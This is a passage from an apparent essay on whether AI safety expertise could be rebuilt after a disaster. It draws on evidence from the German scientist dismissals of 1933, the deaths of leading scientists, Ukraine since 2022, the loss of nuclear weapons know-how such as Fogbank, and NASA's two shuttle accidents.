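*Y* is the output of department *d* in year *t*. The term *a* is the department's usual output, *b* is the change shared by all departments that year, and *ε* is the remainder. *H* is the number of scientists the department lost to dismissal, and *K* is the percentage of its buildings that bombs destroyed. The terms *h* and *k* measure how much each loss still affected output in year *t*. When either returns to zero, the departments that suffered that loss have caught up with the others.

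The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely departments in the same subject differ in output. If output followed a bell curve, a department that started in the middle and dropped by 0.2 standard deviations would be ahead of about 42 per cent of departments instead of 50. A drop of 0.05 would leave it ahead of 48 per cent. The average department had about ten scientists, so losing 10 per cent meant losing one person.

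| | Loss of 10% of scientists | Loss of 10% of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run change in output | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
| 1961 | Still lower | No clear difference from other departments |
| 1970 | Still lower | Perhaps slightly higher than other departments |
| 1980 | Still lower | No lasting loss |

Waldinger estimates that by 1980 the dismissals had reduced the affected departments' output in leading journals by 9,576 papers, or a third. The bombing reduced the output of the departments it hit by 1,028 papers, or about 6 per cent. Old age would have ended most of the dismissed scientists' careers long before 1980. The dismissed mathematicians, for example, had an average age of 43 in 1933, so they would have been about 90.

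The date of recovery from the bombing is less certain than the table suggests. Records of the damage were imperfect, and when Waldinger corrected for this, a department that had lost 10 per cent of its buildings was still 0.11 standard deviations behind in 1961, though it had caught up by 1970. A nuclear war would destroy people and equipment together, so the combined effect of the two losses also matters. Departments that lost both scientists and buildings did worse in 1950 than the two separate effects would predict, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations for a department that lost one scientist and 10 per cent of its buildings.

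Some of the contrast may come from postwar spending. Reconstruction was aimed at the damaged departments, and the universities of Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required students to do up to 1,000 hours of building work. We don't know how quickly the departments that had lost scientists would have recovered with a similar effort to find them good replacements. However, they could have hired the best scientists from three German universities that ended up in Poland or the Soviet Union, since most of the scientists there had to find jobs at universities still in Germany.

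The war provides mixed evidence for the fourth step. Bombs destroyed buildings much more readily than people. They destroyed about 18.5 per cent of homes in what became West Germany but killed between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent of the German population, and scientists were no more likely to disappear from the heavily bombed departments than from the others. Bombs also burned manuscripts and professors' private libraries, and moving things away didn't always help. Bonn's theoretical physicists sent their equipment to a small town in Thuringia, and bombers hit that too. Published papers were safer because libraries in many countries had copies. The fourth step is therefore plausible for a widely copied file, but not for the computers needed to use it.

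### Why did the loss last so long?

The departments stayed small until 1970. By 1980 they were back to full size but still publishing less, so size alone can't explain the lower output. Waldinger found that each dismissal also lowered the average quality of a department's later hires by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations, an effect that lasted until 1980.

Losing a scientist from the top 5 per cent lowered a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, several times the effect of losing an average scientist. One reason is that good scientists attract others. The mathematician David Hilbert helped bring the physicist Max Born to Göttingen, and Born then used his influence to bring the physicist James Franck. Both physicists won Nobel Prizes. Göttingen lost both men in 1933 because of the Nazi government's law, and it also lost anyone they might have recruited next.

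German universities also tended to hire their own former students. Almost 20 per cent of the mathematics PhD students who later got a university post in Germany got it where they had earned their degree. A department with weaker professors trained weaker students and then hired some of them.

This is only partly about tacit knowledge. A department can become unattractive to good scientists without losing any know-how. But recognising good scientists early is also a skill that is hard to write down, and it is closely related to research taste. If no survivors of a disaster could tell a good safety researcher from a confident one, they might put the wrong people in charge, who would then choose the next generation. Waldinger's data can't separate the loss of this skill from a loss of prestige.

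His results also don't measure how long a whole field takes to recover, because they compare departments with one another. German and Austrian universities employed far more scientists in 1980 than in 1926, so a department could have published more than it did before the dismissals and still have been behind its rivals. After a disaster that hit every laboratory, no undamaged rival would draw away the best applicants, so a whole field might recover faster than the departments did, whose losses affected them for almost 50 years. It might also take longer, because nobody would be left to send replacements.

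### Students and colleagues

If unwritten skill passes from person to person, it should matter which people a scientist loses. Waldinger studied this in two more papers on the same dismissals.

The first, *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010), covers 690 students who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students normally took courses for four or five years and then worked on a dissertation for about three. In 1933 and 1934, some of them suddenly lost their professors to dismissals. Göttingen lost almost 60 per cent of its mathematics faculty and Berlin almost 40 per cent. When the Nazi education minister asked Hilbert at a banquet how mathematics was doing in Göttingen, he replied that "there is really none any more". Most of the dismissed professors left the country quickly, so they couldn't keep supervising their students unofficially.

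Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other scientists had cited its professors' work, then estimated how a rise of one standard deviation in that quality affected students.

| Outcome for students | Average | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
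| Received any citations over their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations over their career | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and they don't simply reflect crowded classes, because he allowed separately for the number of students per professor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students of highly cited supervisors suffered most. Losing a famous supervisor's introductions and letter of recommendation could explain part of the effect on careers. The effect on dissertations is better evidence that students had been learning something from these professors that they couldn't get from the library.

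The second paper, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012), is about the professors who stayed. It includes every physicist, chemist and mathematician at the German universities from 1925 to 1938. Waldinger found that losing colleagues from their own department did not reduce how much they published, regardless of how many they lost or how good those colleagues were. He had expected those who lost excellent colleagues to publish less. In a 2009 version he also looked at losses within specialisms, such as theoretical physics, in each department and found the same result.

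That version did find that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. Losing a former co-author didn't measurably reduce output if the two hadn't published together in the previous four years. Many co-authors lived in different cities and kept in touch by letter.

Another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* offers a possible explanation for why the results differ between students and professors. Young researchers depend on their local department because they don't yet know many people elsewhere, while established professors already have a network and the skills that come with it. If this is right, scientists learn much of what they need from supervision and joint work, and rather little from having clever colleagues nearby.

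The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed a second test of this, because about 10 per cent of Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992. Borjas and Doran studied those who stayed. Again, losing colleagues at the same institution had no real effect on how much they published. Mathematicians with very good co-authors published 8 per cent less for every 10 per cent of their collaborators who left. Those who lost rivals working on the same topics published more, probably because there was less competition for jobs, money and journal space.

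Local contact may still matter in some circumstances. Bosquet and co-authors used a national contest that decides where French researchers work, and found that academics benefit from colleagues close to them in specialism, age and gender, even without writing papers together. Counts of papers would also miss some of what colleagues tell each other, such as a warning that stops someone from publishing a mistake.

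For AI safety, these studies suggest that an experienced researcher who survived a disaster might keep working fairly well without the rest of the office, as long as close collaborators were alive and reachable. Newcomers would struggle more. Losing the people who supervise newcomers' first projects may do more damage than losing the lunchtime exchange of ideas described in interviews that FAR AI published. A plan to protect safety know-how would then need to keep a few good supervisors together with students, not just keep as many experts as possible alive.

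### Where the exiles went

Most of the dismissed German scientists kept working. The director of the London School of Economics set up the Academic Assistance Council to help them in April 1933, the month the law passed. Some of the exiles later founded their own organisation, which published a list of about 1,650 displaced scholars in the mid-1930s so that foreign universities could hire them. Most of the dismissed scientists who emigrated found university jobs, many of them in the United States.

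*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser et al., 2014) compares patenting across 166 chemical fields in which German or Austrian academics had been active. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent more in the fields of chemists who came to the United States than in the fields of other German chemists.

That figure could mislead if the émigrés ended up in fields that were going to grow anyway, or were kept out of the best ones. Exclusion was a real possibility because antisemitism was common among American employers. The chemical company Du Pont rejected the leading biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish. So the researchers made another estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, wherever they later went, and it put the increase at 71 per cent.

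The increase came from new people entering these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields, and not from established American inventors becoming more productive. People who invented something with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s, and their own collaborators also became more productive. Moser attributes the delay to the time it takes for knowledge to pass from a professor to a collaborator. This fits the other studies, in which working together mattered but being nearby did not.

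So the knowledge that Göttingen lost survived elsewhere, much as safety researchers who left OpenAI took their skills to other companies. But the exiles needed somewhere to go, and the United States had universities, laboratories, chemical companies and young people who were free to study chemistry. A disaster confined to San Francisco might have a similar result if London, Montreal or Beijing took in the survivors. After a disaster that ruined every rich country, there might be no place able to benefit from the experts that others lost. A list like the one of displaced scholars would be inexpensive and useful in either case.

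### When a leading scientist dies

Studies of scientists who died unexpectedly are in one respect a closer comparison to a catastrophe than the cases of exile, because the exiles could still write letters and take on students.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the collaborators of 112 leading academics who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

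Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how a leading scientist's death affected people in the field who had not been collaborators. They started with 12,935 eminent life scientists and picked out 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. For each one, an algorithm took the scientist's recent papers and used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same topics. These sets of papers defined small subfields, which the researchers compared with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

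After the scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. This second group was much larger, so its extra papers made up for the whole loss within five years. Most of these outsiders came from other fields and were not the scientist's old rivals. Their work was also unusually influential, and the number of their papers in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent.

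The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but did not continue its research in the same way. All of the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the subfield's earlier literature. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a famous scientist, and they brought in ideas from elsewhere once that scientist was gone. The old group's unpublished knowledge probably did not pass to them, and by the usual measures the subfield did fine without it.

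This is some of the best evidence against the argument. It suggests that a field can lose its most experienced people and return to its old level of activity in five years, with newcomers who never learned the old skills. AI safety could get such newcomers from machine learning, computer security or statistics, and a fresh start might even help because its experts disagree so much.

There are two reasons to expect a slower recovery in AI safety. First, Azoulay and colleagues found signs that fewer outsiders entered a subfield when it relied on a narrow set of techniques or its members formed a tight group, and much of AI safety fits that description. If the surviving members are what keeps outsiders away, a disaster that killed them too would remove that obstacle, but also the people who could explain the techniques. Second, each subfield had lost only one leader, while the rest of medicine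 kept its grants, journals and hospitals. The researchers also warn against applying their results to fields organised very differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work, and training the best AI models looks more like that than like the work of a typical medical laboratory.

Citations are also a better measure of success in medicine than in AI safety. Experiments and patients' outcomes usually expose a wrong medical idea eventually, but AI safety researchers may wait years for that kind of feedback.

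### Ukraine since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has scattered scientists who have email, laptops and online journals. Ganguli and Waldinger (2024), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 per cent fewer research papers. About 5 per cent of the most prolific scientists were publishing from a foreign institution, and the war had damaged buildings or equipment at 22 per cent of the top universities. The number of papers Ukrainian scientists wrote with Russian scientists fell by more than 40 per cent.

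The war disrupted people's lives much more than a 10 per cent drop suggests. According to *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025), about 12 per cent of Ukraine's scientists had moved, roughly half of them abroad, and nearly 30 per cent had to work remotely. The war had damaged 1,443 buildings at 177 institutions and 643 pieces of research equipment. At least 1,518 scientists had volunteered for the armed forces. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026) reports that 146 scholars were killed, some while serving in the army and some in missile attacks.

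Ukrainian science therefore kept most of its output through a major war, at least at first. The eventual loss could be larger, because papers take time to write and publish, and many of those from 2022 must have described work done before the invasion. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) adds that counting publications probably misses many scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Still, the 2022 figures fit the earlier finding that researchers with a network can continue from a distance. They would be less reassuring for a disaster that cut off the internet.

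Ganguli and Waldinger attribute the fall in Ukraine's research output mainly to the loss of people rather than to damaged buildings, as in wartime Germany. They recommend helping scientists stay in research and return after the war. But expensive equipment still matters. Output has fallen in fields that need a lot of resources, among both scientists who left Ukraine and those who stayed.

### Would AI follow the same pattern?

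Equipment is the most obvious difference between AI and the science of the 1930s. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012) cautions that modern research relies much more on costly machines such as particle accelerators. Waldinger's measure of physical loss was also fairly crude, since it recorded the percentage of a department's buildings that bombs had destroyed but not what was inside them. By that measure, bombing hurt chemists no more than mathematicians, even though chemists depend far more on laboratories.

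One reason may be that universities could share their remaining buildings among departments. When Waldinger used the average damage to all of a university's science buildings, the short-run effect of losing 10 per cent of them rose from 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations. A chemistry department whose building was damaged could borrow rooms from the physicists. An AI company that lost its data centre in a war could not borrow another so easily, especially if the chip factories had been destroyed too.

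The differences between the three German subjects raise a harder problem for the argument. Measured by citations, the damage was largest and most persistent in mathematics, followed by physics and then chemistry. If a good written record protected a field when it lost its people, mathematics should have recovered fastest, because it is about as well documented as a science can be. A published proof is supposed to contain every step that a trained reader needs, and copies of the journals survived the war. However, none of these studies was designed to compare a field that depends on tacit knowledge with one that doesn't, let alone AI safety with AI capabilities.

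Waldinger's explanation is that the dismissed mathematicians and physicists were better, compared with their colleagues, than the dismissed chemists. That seems right, but it means the damage depended on how good the missing people were, not on how much of their subject was written down. AI capabilities research could suffer in the same way. A company that lost its best researchers might fall behind for decades even with all its code and papers intact, and the gap between capabilities and safety would then be smaller than the argument assumes.

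However, the comparison only covers new research. German engineers could still use theorems from before 1933 even after mathematicians left Göttingen, and survivors of a disaster could still run an AI model that none of them knew how to improve.

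## Has technical skill been lost while its documents survived?

The studies of dismissed and dead scientists measure how much a department or field published, not whether anyone lost the ability to make something that earlier people could make. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case for that question. Few people know how to design them, the American laboratories have kept their papers for eighty years, and several countries have tried to repeat work they had stolen, inherited or once done themselves.

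The case is mainly relevant to AI capabilities, since survivors trying to train a good model from old papers would be in much the same position as a country trying to build a bomb from old documents. If documents weren't enough to build the bomb, less of the know-how behind AI capabilities may be written down than the argument requires.

### The argument that weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as physics. They argued that if design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a later government would still have the documents but would have to repeat something like the original invention. They therefore disagreed with the common claim that nuclear disarmament can't last because nobody can uninvent the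 bomb. They also thought that a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss of knowledge even if every country kept its weapons.

A month later, for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they made the case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The article ends with an appeal for disarmament, so they had a reason to hope they were right. They still expected textbook physics to survive anything "short of social catastrophe", and accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

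Their history starts with the Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists expected that once they had the nuclear material, building the bomb would be easy. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

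Other countries then tried to repeat the work, with varying amounts of help. The cases below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, from Dennis, and from Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007).

| Country | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American design | Took four years, slightly longer than the original |
| Britain | Several scientists who had worked on the original | Took longer than the original and ended with a different design |
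| Pakistan | Chinese blueprints, if news reports are right | The blueprints seem to have saved little time |
| Iraq | Equipment bought abroad | Had not solved all the problems by its defeat in the Gulf War |
| South Africa | Scientists with civilian nuclear training, some of it American or European | Built weapons in a small programme that took some short cuts |

The Soviet Union had stolen documents, some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full support, yet it took at least as long to copy the bomb as the Americans had taken to invent it. But it also had to build a whole nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, however good the documents were. So the four years the programme took are an upper limit on how long Soviet designers needed to develop the skills that the documents left out.

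British scientists had first-hand experience and still didn't produce a quick copy, so Britain seems to be better evidence. However, a 1946 American law had cut them off from their old colleagues. They also changed the design partly because they worried about its safety, so it is hard to tell how far they were unable to copy the original and how far they chose not to.

Carrigan gives an example of how small a missing piece of knowledge can be. Engineers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme had the materials and plenty of written information, but many of their machines kept destroying themselves because the technicians who assembled them were leaving out a simple precaution that looked too trivial to matter. The engineers worked this out by themselves, after losing a number of machines and probably some weeks.

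She also found that countries with successful weapons programmes rarely hire foreign weapons scientists. There was no mass exodus of unemployed Soviet experts to hostile states after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Western governments had feared one. Successful programmes relied almost entirely on their own people, many of whom had trained abroad in related civilian work. This suggests that general training in a neighbouring field can replace much of the specific skill, given time.

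Nobody on the Manhattan Project had built an atomic bomb before. But Dennis points out that many American physicists of that generation had grown up building amateur radios, so they could already solder, trace faults and read circuit diagrams. A society that kept its programmers and electrical engineers would have a similar head start in rebuilding AI.

### How long does it take to train a designer?

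MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and at Lawrence Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory. Both laboratories put much of their knowledge into computer programs, known as codes, that simulate a nuclear explosion. By 1995 a single code could be a million lines long. But the designers stressed that the codes didn't remove the need for human judgement.

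Figures from Dennis help to explain this. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests checked the codes rather than a particular weapon, and designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. With errors that large, a code can't always show whether a seemingly minor design change will matter, so somebody has to judge.

An excellent astrophysicist needed about ten years to become a designer with that judgement. Dennis counted only 50 such people in the United States even at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no more than a few dozen in 1995, and the number was falling fast as senior staff retired.

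A group this small depends on a steady supply of trainees. Suppose a designer works for 25 years after ten years of training. To keep 50 designers, a country has to finish training two a year, which means having about 20 in training at any time. If it takes on nobody for a decade, it will end up 20 designers short, and however many trainees it then hires, filling the gap will take at least ten years. If a disaster killed all the designers, replacing them would probably take longer, because the ten-year figure assumes experienced teachers.

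Livermore's early history is the closest thing to a test of whether documents alone can pass on technical skill. The United States founded the nuclear weapons laboratory in 1952 and gave its designers access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

The Livermore group was able and well trained, and it worked in the same country as Los Alamos with access to the same secrets. Still, I wouldn't put too much weight on its early failures, because it was trying to build completely different weapons with unfamiliar materials and techniques. Failing to copy a Los Alamos design exactly would have been better evidence that the written instructions were incomplete. Livermore also recovered from its bad start, and by 2009 its staff were checking Los Alamos's designs.

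### Could outsiders do it from public documents?

The best test of the argument about AI would give newcomers the written record and no contact with experts. Livermore ran something close to this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, which tested whether a country with no experience of nuclear weapons could design one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about the subject. Using only unclassified sources, they succeeded in producing "a credible weapon design".

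This counts against the view that design knowledge is lost when the designers are gone. Three outsiders reached a basic design without an apprenticeship, working from a public record that contained much less than the files Livermore's founders could read.

But a design is credible if experts believe it would work, and experts can be wrong. Livermore's own designers presumably believed in the two devices that failed. The three physicists never had to build anything, so they didn't need a factory, nuclear material, or machinists who knew how to work with it. Their result fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's concession about crude devices, but it doesn't show whether outsiders could have matched the refined weapons the laboratories were making by then.

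The equivalent for AI would be three good computer scientists reading the published papers and writing a sensible plan for training a language model. I expect they could write the plan, but carrying it out would probably be harder. The K2 team had trained a large model before and still had to go back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times in its largest run.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. What it is and what it does are secret. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later had great trouble making more.

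In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. This required new Fogbank, a material used in the warhead. By then the old production plant was gone, and only a small pilot plant remained. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

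NNSA recognised the danger early. It planned to build a new plant in time to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at its Tennessee site in 30 years, so the people there had little recent experience of running such a project. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments.

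Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003 because NNSA moved the money to other weapons. When work resumed, the staff discovered through practice that certain techniques made a large difference to the quality of the material. A sparse record is likely to omit this kind of detail.

NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its review of an earlier refurbishment, NNSA had warned against relying on past success in this way.

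In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It declared an emergency, named "Code Blue", and made Fogbank a priority across the laboratories and factories, but it still missed its deadline. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop the substitute after all;
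- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

The largest item therefore partly paid for keeping another skill from being lost. NNSA's estimates for the whole W76 programme ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion in the mid-2000s, so the overrun was about 1 to 3 per cent of the estimated total.

GAO noted that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the programme, and thought that NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using Fogbank as an argument for new weapons, took the audit as evidence of poor planning and management. That seems a fair explanation of the missed deadline, but even with good management the staff would still have had to relearn the lost process, though with more time to do it.

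In 2009, the laboratory at Los Alamos published its own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (title given in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*). The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes the laboratory's explanation that most of the people from the original production were no longer available, so staff reconstructed the process from historical records.

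The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a list of questions and answers in which NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it. The agency said that because it had closed the plant, it had to build a new capability from scratch, which is always hard. It conceded that retirements had made the job harder. By its account, the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old, and successful production had begun in spring 2008.

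The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "knowledge" can mean either the recipe or the ability to make the material. NNSA may well be right that it never lost the recipe, but in March 2007 it couldn't make the material, whatever its files contained. Everyone involved also had an interest in the answer. NNSA was defending its competence, supporters of new warheads used Fogbank as evidence that old ones couldn't last, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants disarmament, concluded that production had only needed more attention.

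Fogbank is a flawed test of whether documents are enough, because many of the documents never existed. It is better evidence about whether lost skill can be recovered. NNSA had thin records and almost none of the original staff, but it got the skill back about eight years after it decided to try. Much of that time went on construction and on periods when the work had little money. However, NNSA could call on several laboratories, its other factories and commercial companies, none of which survivors of a nuclear war would have.

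NNSA found a cheaper solution for another weapon, the B61 bomb. After failing to develop a replacement for a material it no longer made, it reused the original material from retired bombs. Survivors could similarly run old AI models on salvaged chips without understanding how to make either. But such supplies are limited. NNSA had enough material partly because the government had cut the number of bombs it needed to refurbish by about two-thirds.

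### Does the knowledge vanish or change?

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, long enough ago to check MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction about a test ban. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed tests, would probably say they were right. He told Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine (2026) that the scientists were too busy to record what they knew, so they passed it from person to person, and "now a lot of it is gone".

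A critic of the uninvention argument replied in 2007 that people in many specialities hold tacit knowledge about weapons, so it doesn't all depend on a few designers, and that this knowledge changes more than it vanishes. After 1992 the laboratories found other ways to gain confidence in their weapons, mainly simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion, and their staff became good at those. Los Alamos is now designing the W93, the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years. The test ban hasn't uninvented nuclear weapons so far, although one engineer on the W93 describes parts of the work as "uncharted territory".

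I find the critic's point about specialities convincing, but it also gives pessimists some support. Dennis also stresses that the machinists and weapons assemblers had tacit knowledge of their own, which was just as essential. When many people each hold a different part of the knowledge, the death of one expert won't destroy the whole, but one missing part may be enough to stop production. If a product needs 20 rare skills and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that all 20 survive is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Fogbank was one missing part in an industry that was otherwise still working.

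Knowledge can also change gradually only if people keep doing the work. The American laboratories never closed, so older staff overlapped with younger staff for decades, and new methods could develop alongside the old ones. A catastrophe that emptied the laboratories would prevent this.

Even the codified part needs upkeep. Los Alamos wrote most of its weapons codes for ordinary processors, but the newest supercomputers get most of their computing power from graphics processors, which are also used to train AI models. Programs written only for ordinary processors won't run on graphics processors, so the staff are rewriting the codes. AI software also depends on the type of chip it was written for, so a disk full of training code might be of little use to survivors who had to build a different kind.

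Tacit knowledge may not be the main factor in whether a technology comes back. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. To make disarmament hard to reverse, governments would have to dismantle the whole system, not only let tacit knowledge fade. If the institutions survive and still want the weapons, they will probably pay for people to relearn the skills. After a disaster, rival armies and companies would want capable AI and would fund the recovery of capabilities, but it is much less clear who would pay to recover alignment research.

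### How do the laboratories preserve knowledge now?

Los Alamos has a more urgent version of the problem today, because more than half of its staff have worked there for less than five years. Its response shows what a well-funded organisation does after decades of losing experts.

The laboratory's National Security Research Center, founded in 2019, holds tens of millions of items and is digitising them. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents, so they use AI models to summarise each one and pick out its keywords. A chatbot named Terrier can now search more than two million documents. It answers questions with passages from the documents instead of writing a general answer, which makes the results easier to check.

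Good records from a closed factory can be very valuable. Between 1952 and 1989, the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the cores of most of the warheads in the American stockpile, and its staff documented their work thoroughly. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of their reports, laboratory notebooks and procedures in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos's data division says these records improve decisions today. Similar records would have helped NNSA remake Fogbank.

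Over eight years, a small team at the laboratory has also made more than 100 videos of staff, many close to retirement, explaining how they worked and why they made particular decisions. The W93 team is writing down the reasons for its choices as it makes them, so that the designers of the next warhead won't have to guess.

For the most difficult skills, though, Los Alamos still relies on teaching. Its three-year course in weapons science takes 10 to 15 people at a time, for up to 20 hours a week. At another facility, recent graduates train alongside the operators of a large accelerator. David Moir, a physicist who had been at the laboratory for 54 years, proposed this training because he worried about where the next generation would come from.

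A few figures give a rough idea of how much documents can replace. For the W93, the laboratory put everything a new employee should read into one online package, which it estimates saves each person 55 hours of searching. The three-year course takes up to about 3,000 hours. Even with the archive, the videos and the course, a weapons physicist needs 5 to 10 years to become truly productive, which is not much better than the ten years Dennis gave in 2013.

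An AI company could copy most of this quite cheaply and keep the archive, the videos and the search tool in a vault, but it couldn't preserve the teachers that way.

### Knowing that it can be done

Building a powerful technology such as nuclear weapons also takes unwritten skill, and organisations have lost some of it. The history of nuclear weapons therefore doesn't support a sharp contrast between capabilities that survive in documents and safety skills that are lost when people die. In most of these cases, though, people regained the lost skill within about a decade, even when they had no experienced teacher. The main exception is Iraq, which ran out of time. All of these programmes had the support of a working state, so survivors of a global disaster would probably take longer.

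Later bomb builders had another advantage, which survivors would share. Until the first test in 1945, the scientists at Los Alamos didn't know whether their most difficult design would work. As Dennis points out, nobody who has tried since has had to wonder whether a bomb is possible. After a failure, they know that the fault lies in their own work rather than in the idea, and that it is worth continuing. Survivors would likewise know that a large network trained on enough text becomes a capable AI system, so they could keep trying until they had one.

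The survivors would have only part of this advantage with alignment. They might know from the records that researchers had greatly reduced deception in small models, and could try to repeat it. But as of 2026 nobody has shown that an AI far more capable than people can be aligned, so nobody could tell the survivors that a solution exists, or roughly what it looks like. They might also find it harder to learn from failure. The Livermore group knew at once that its test had failed, because the tower was still there, but a safety method's failure could go unnoticed for years.

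## Do safety practices fade faster than technical skill?

The weapons laboratories lost skills that they had stopped using. The argument about AI is more specifically that people can keep a technology working while their safety practice declines. Accident reports are a good source of evidence on this, because investigators reconstruct how an organisation behaved in the years before the accident. NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, and a public inquiry followed each loss.

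### Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, with seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that O-rings had eroded and foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, although the design allowed for neither. After the first such incident, engineers concluded that the shuttle could withstand the damage. Each safe landing then seemed to confirm this, so managers gradually accepted worse damage. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave the problem a lower priority than earlier foam losses and put off the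 deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

The commission that investigated Challenger had criticised this way of thinking in 1986, and NASA had acted on many of its recommendations.

| Problem in 1986 | NASA's response | Situation by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff had no independence | Created a safety office at headquarters | Safety staff elsewhere still got their money from the programmes they checked |
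| NASA launched more often than its resources allowed | Stopped launching private satellites | The space station's timetable created the same pressure |
| Nobody analysed trends in recurring faults | Introduced new categories for faults | There was still no systematic way to spot trends |
| Engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Changed the review before each flight | Engineers had to prove that the foam strike was dangerous |

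The commission's 1986 report clearly asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office within two months but didn't give it that authority, as the government's audit office pointed out in 1990. In 1999 a review team warned that NASA was using past success to justify greater risks, and in 2002 a task force found that NASA had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt a mission. NASA therefore had the 1986 report and at least three later warnings on file before Columbia's last flight.

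NASA's reforms after 1986 weren't enough, partly because of money. The shuttle programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut its safety staff, assuming contractors would take over the work, and dropped more than half of its mandatory inspection points. The investigators found one person holding three safety jobs at once. NASA also made little use of its own accidents in training, and its database of lessons was voluntary. The reforms even did some harm, because seeing how much had changed made managers overconfident about safety.

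The engineers could still recognise danger. The day after Columbia's launch, groups at several NASA centres began to analyse the foam strike without waiting for orders, and some asked the Defense Department for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers cancelled the request and apologised to the department because the engineers hadn't gone through the proper channels. They had at least some of the know-how but couldn't get anyone to act on it. Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI's culture. Safety researchers who survived a disaster with all their skills would still need somebody to give them authority.

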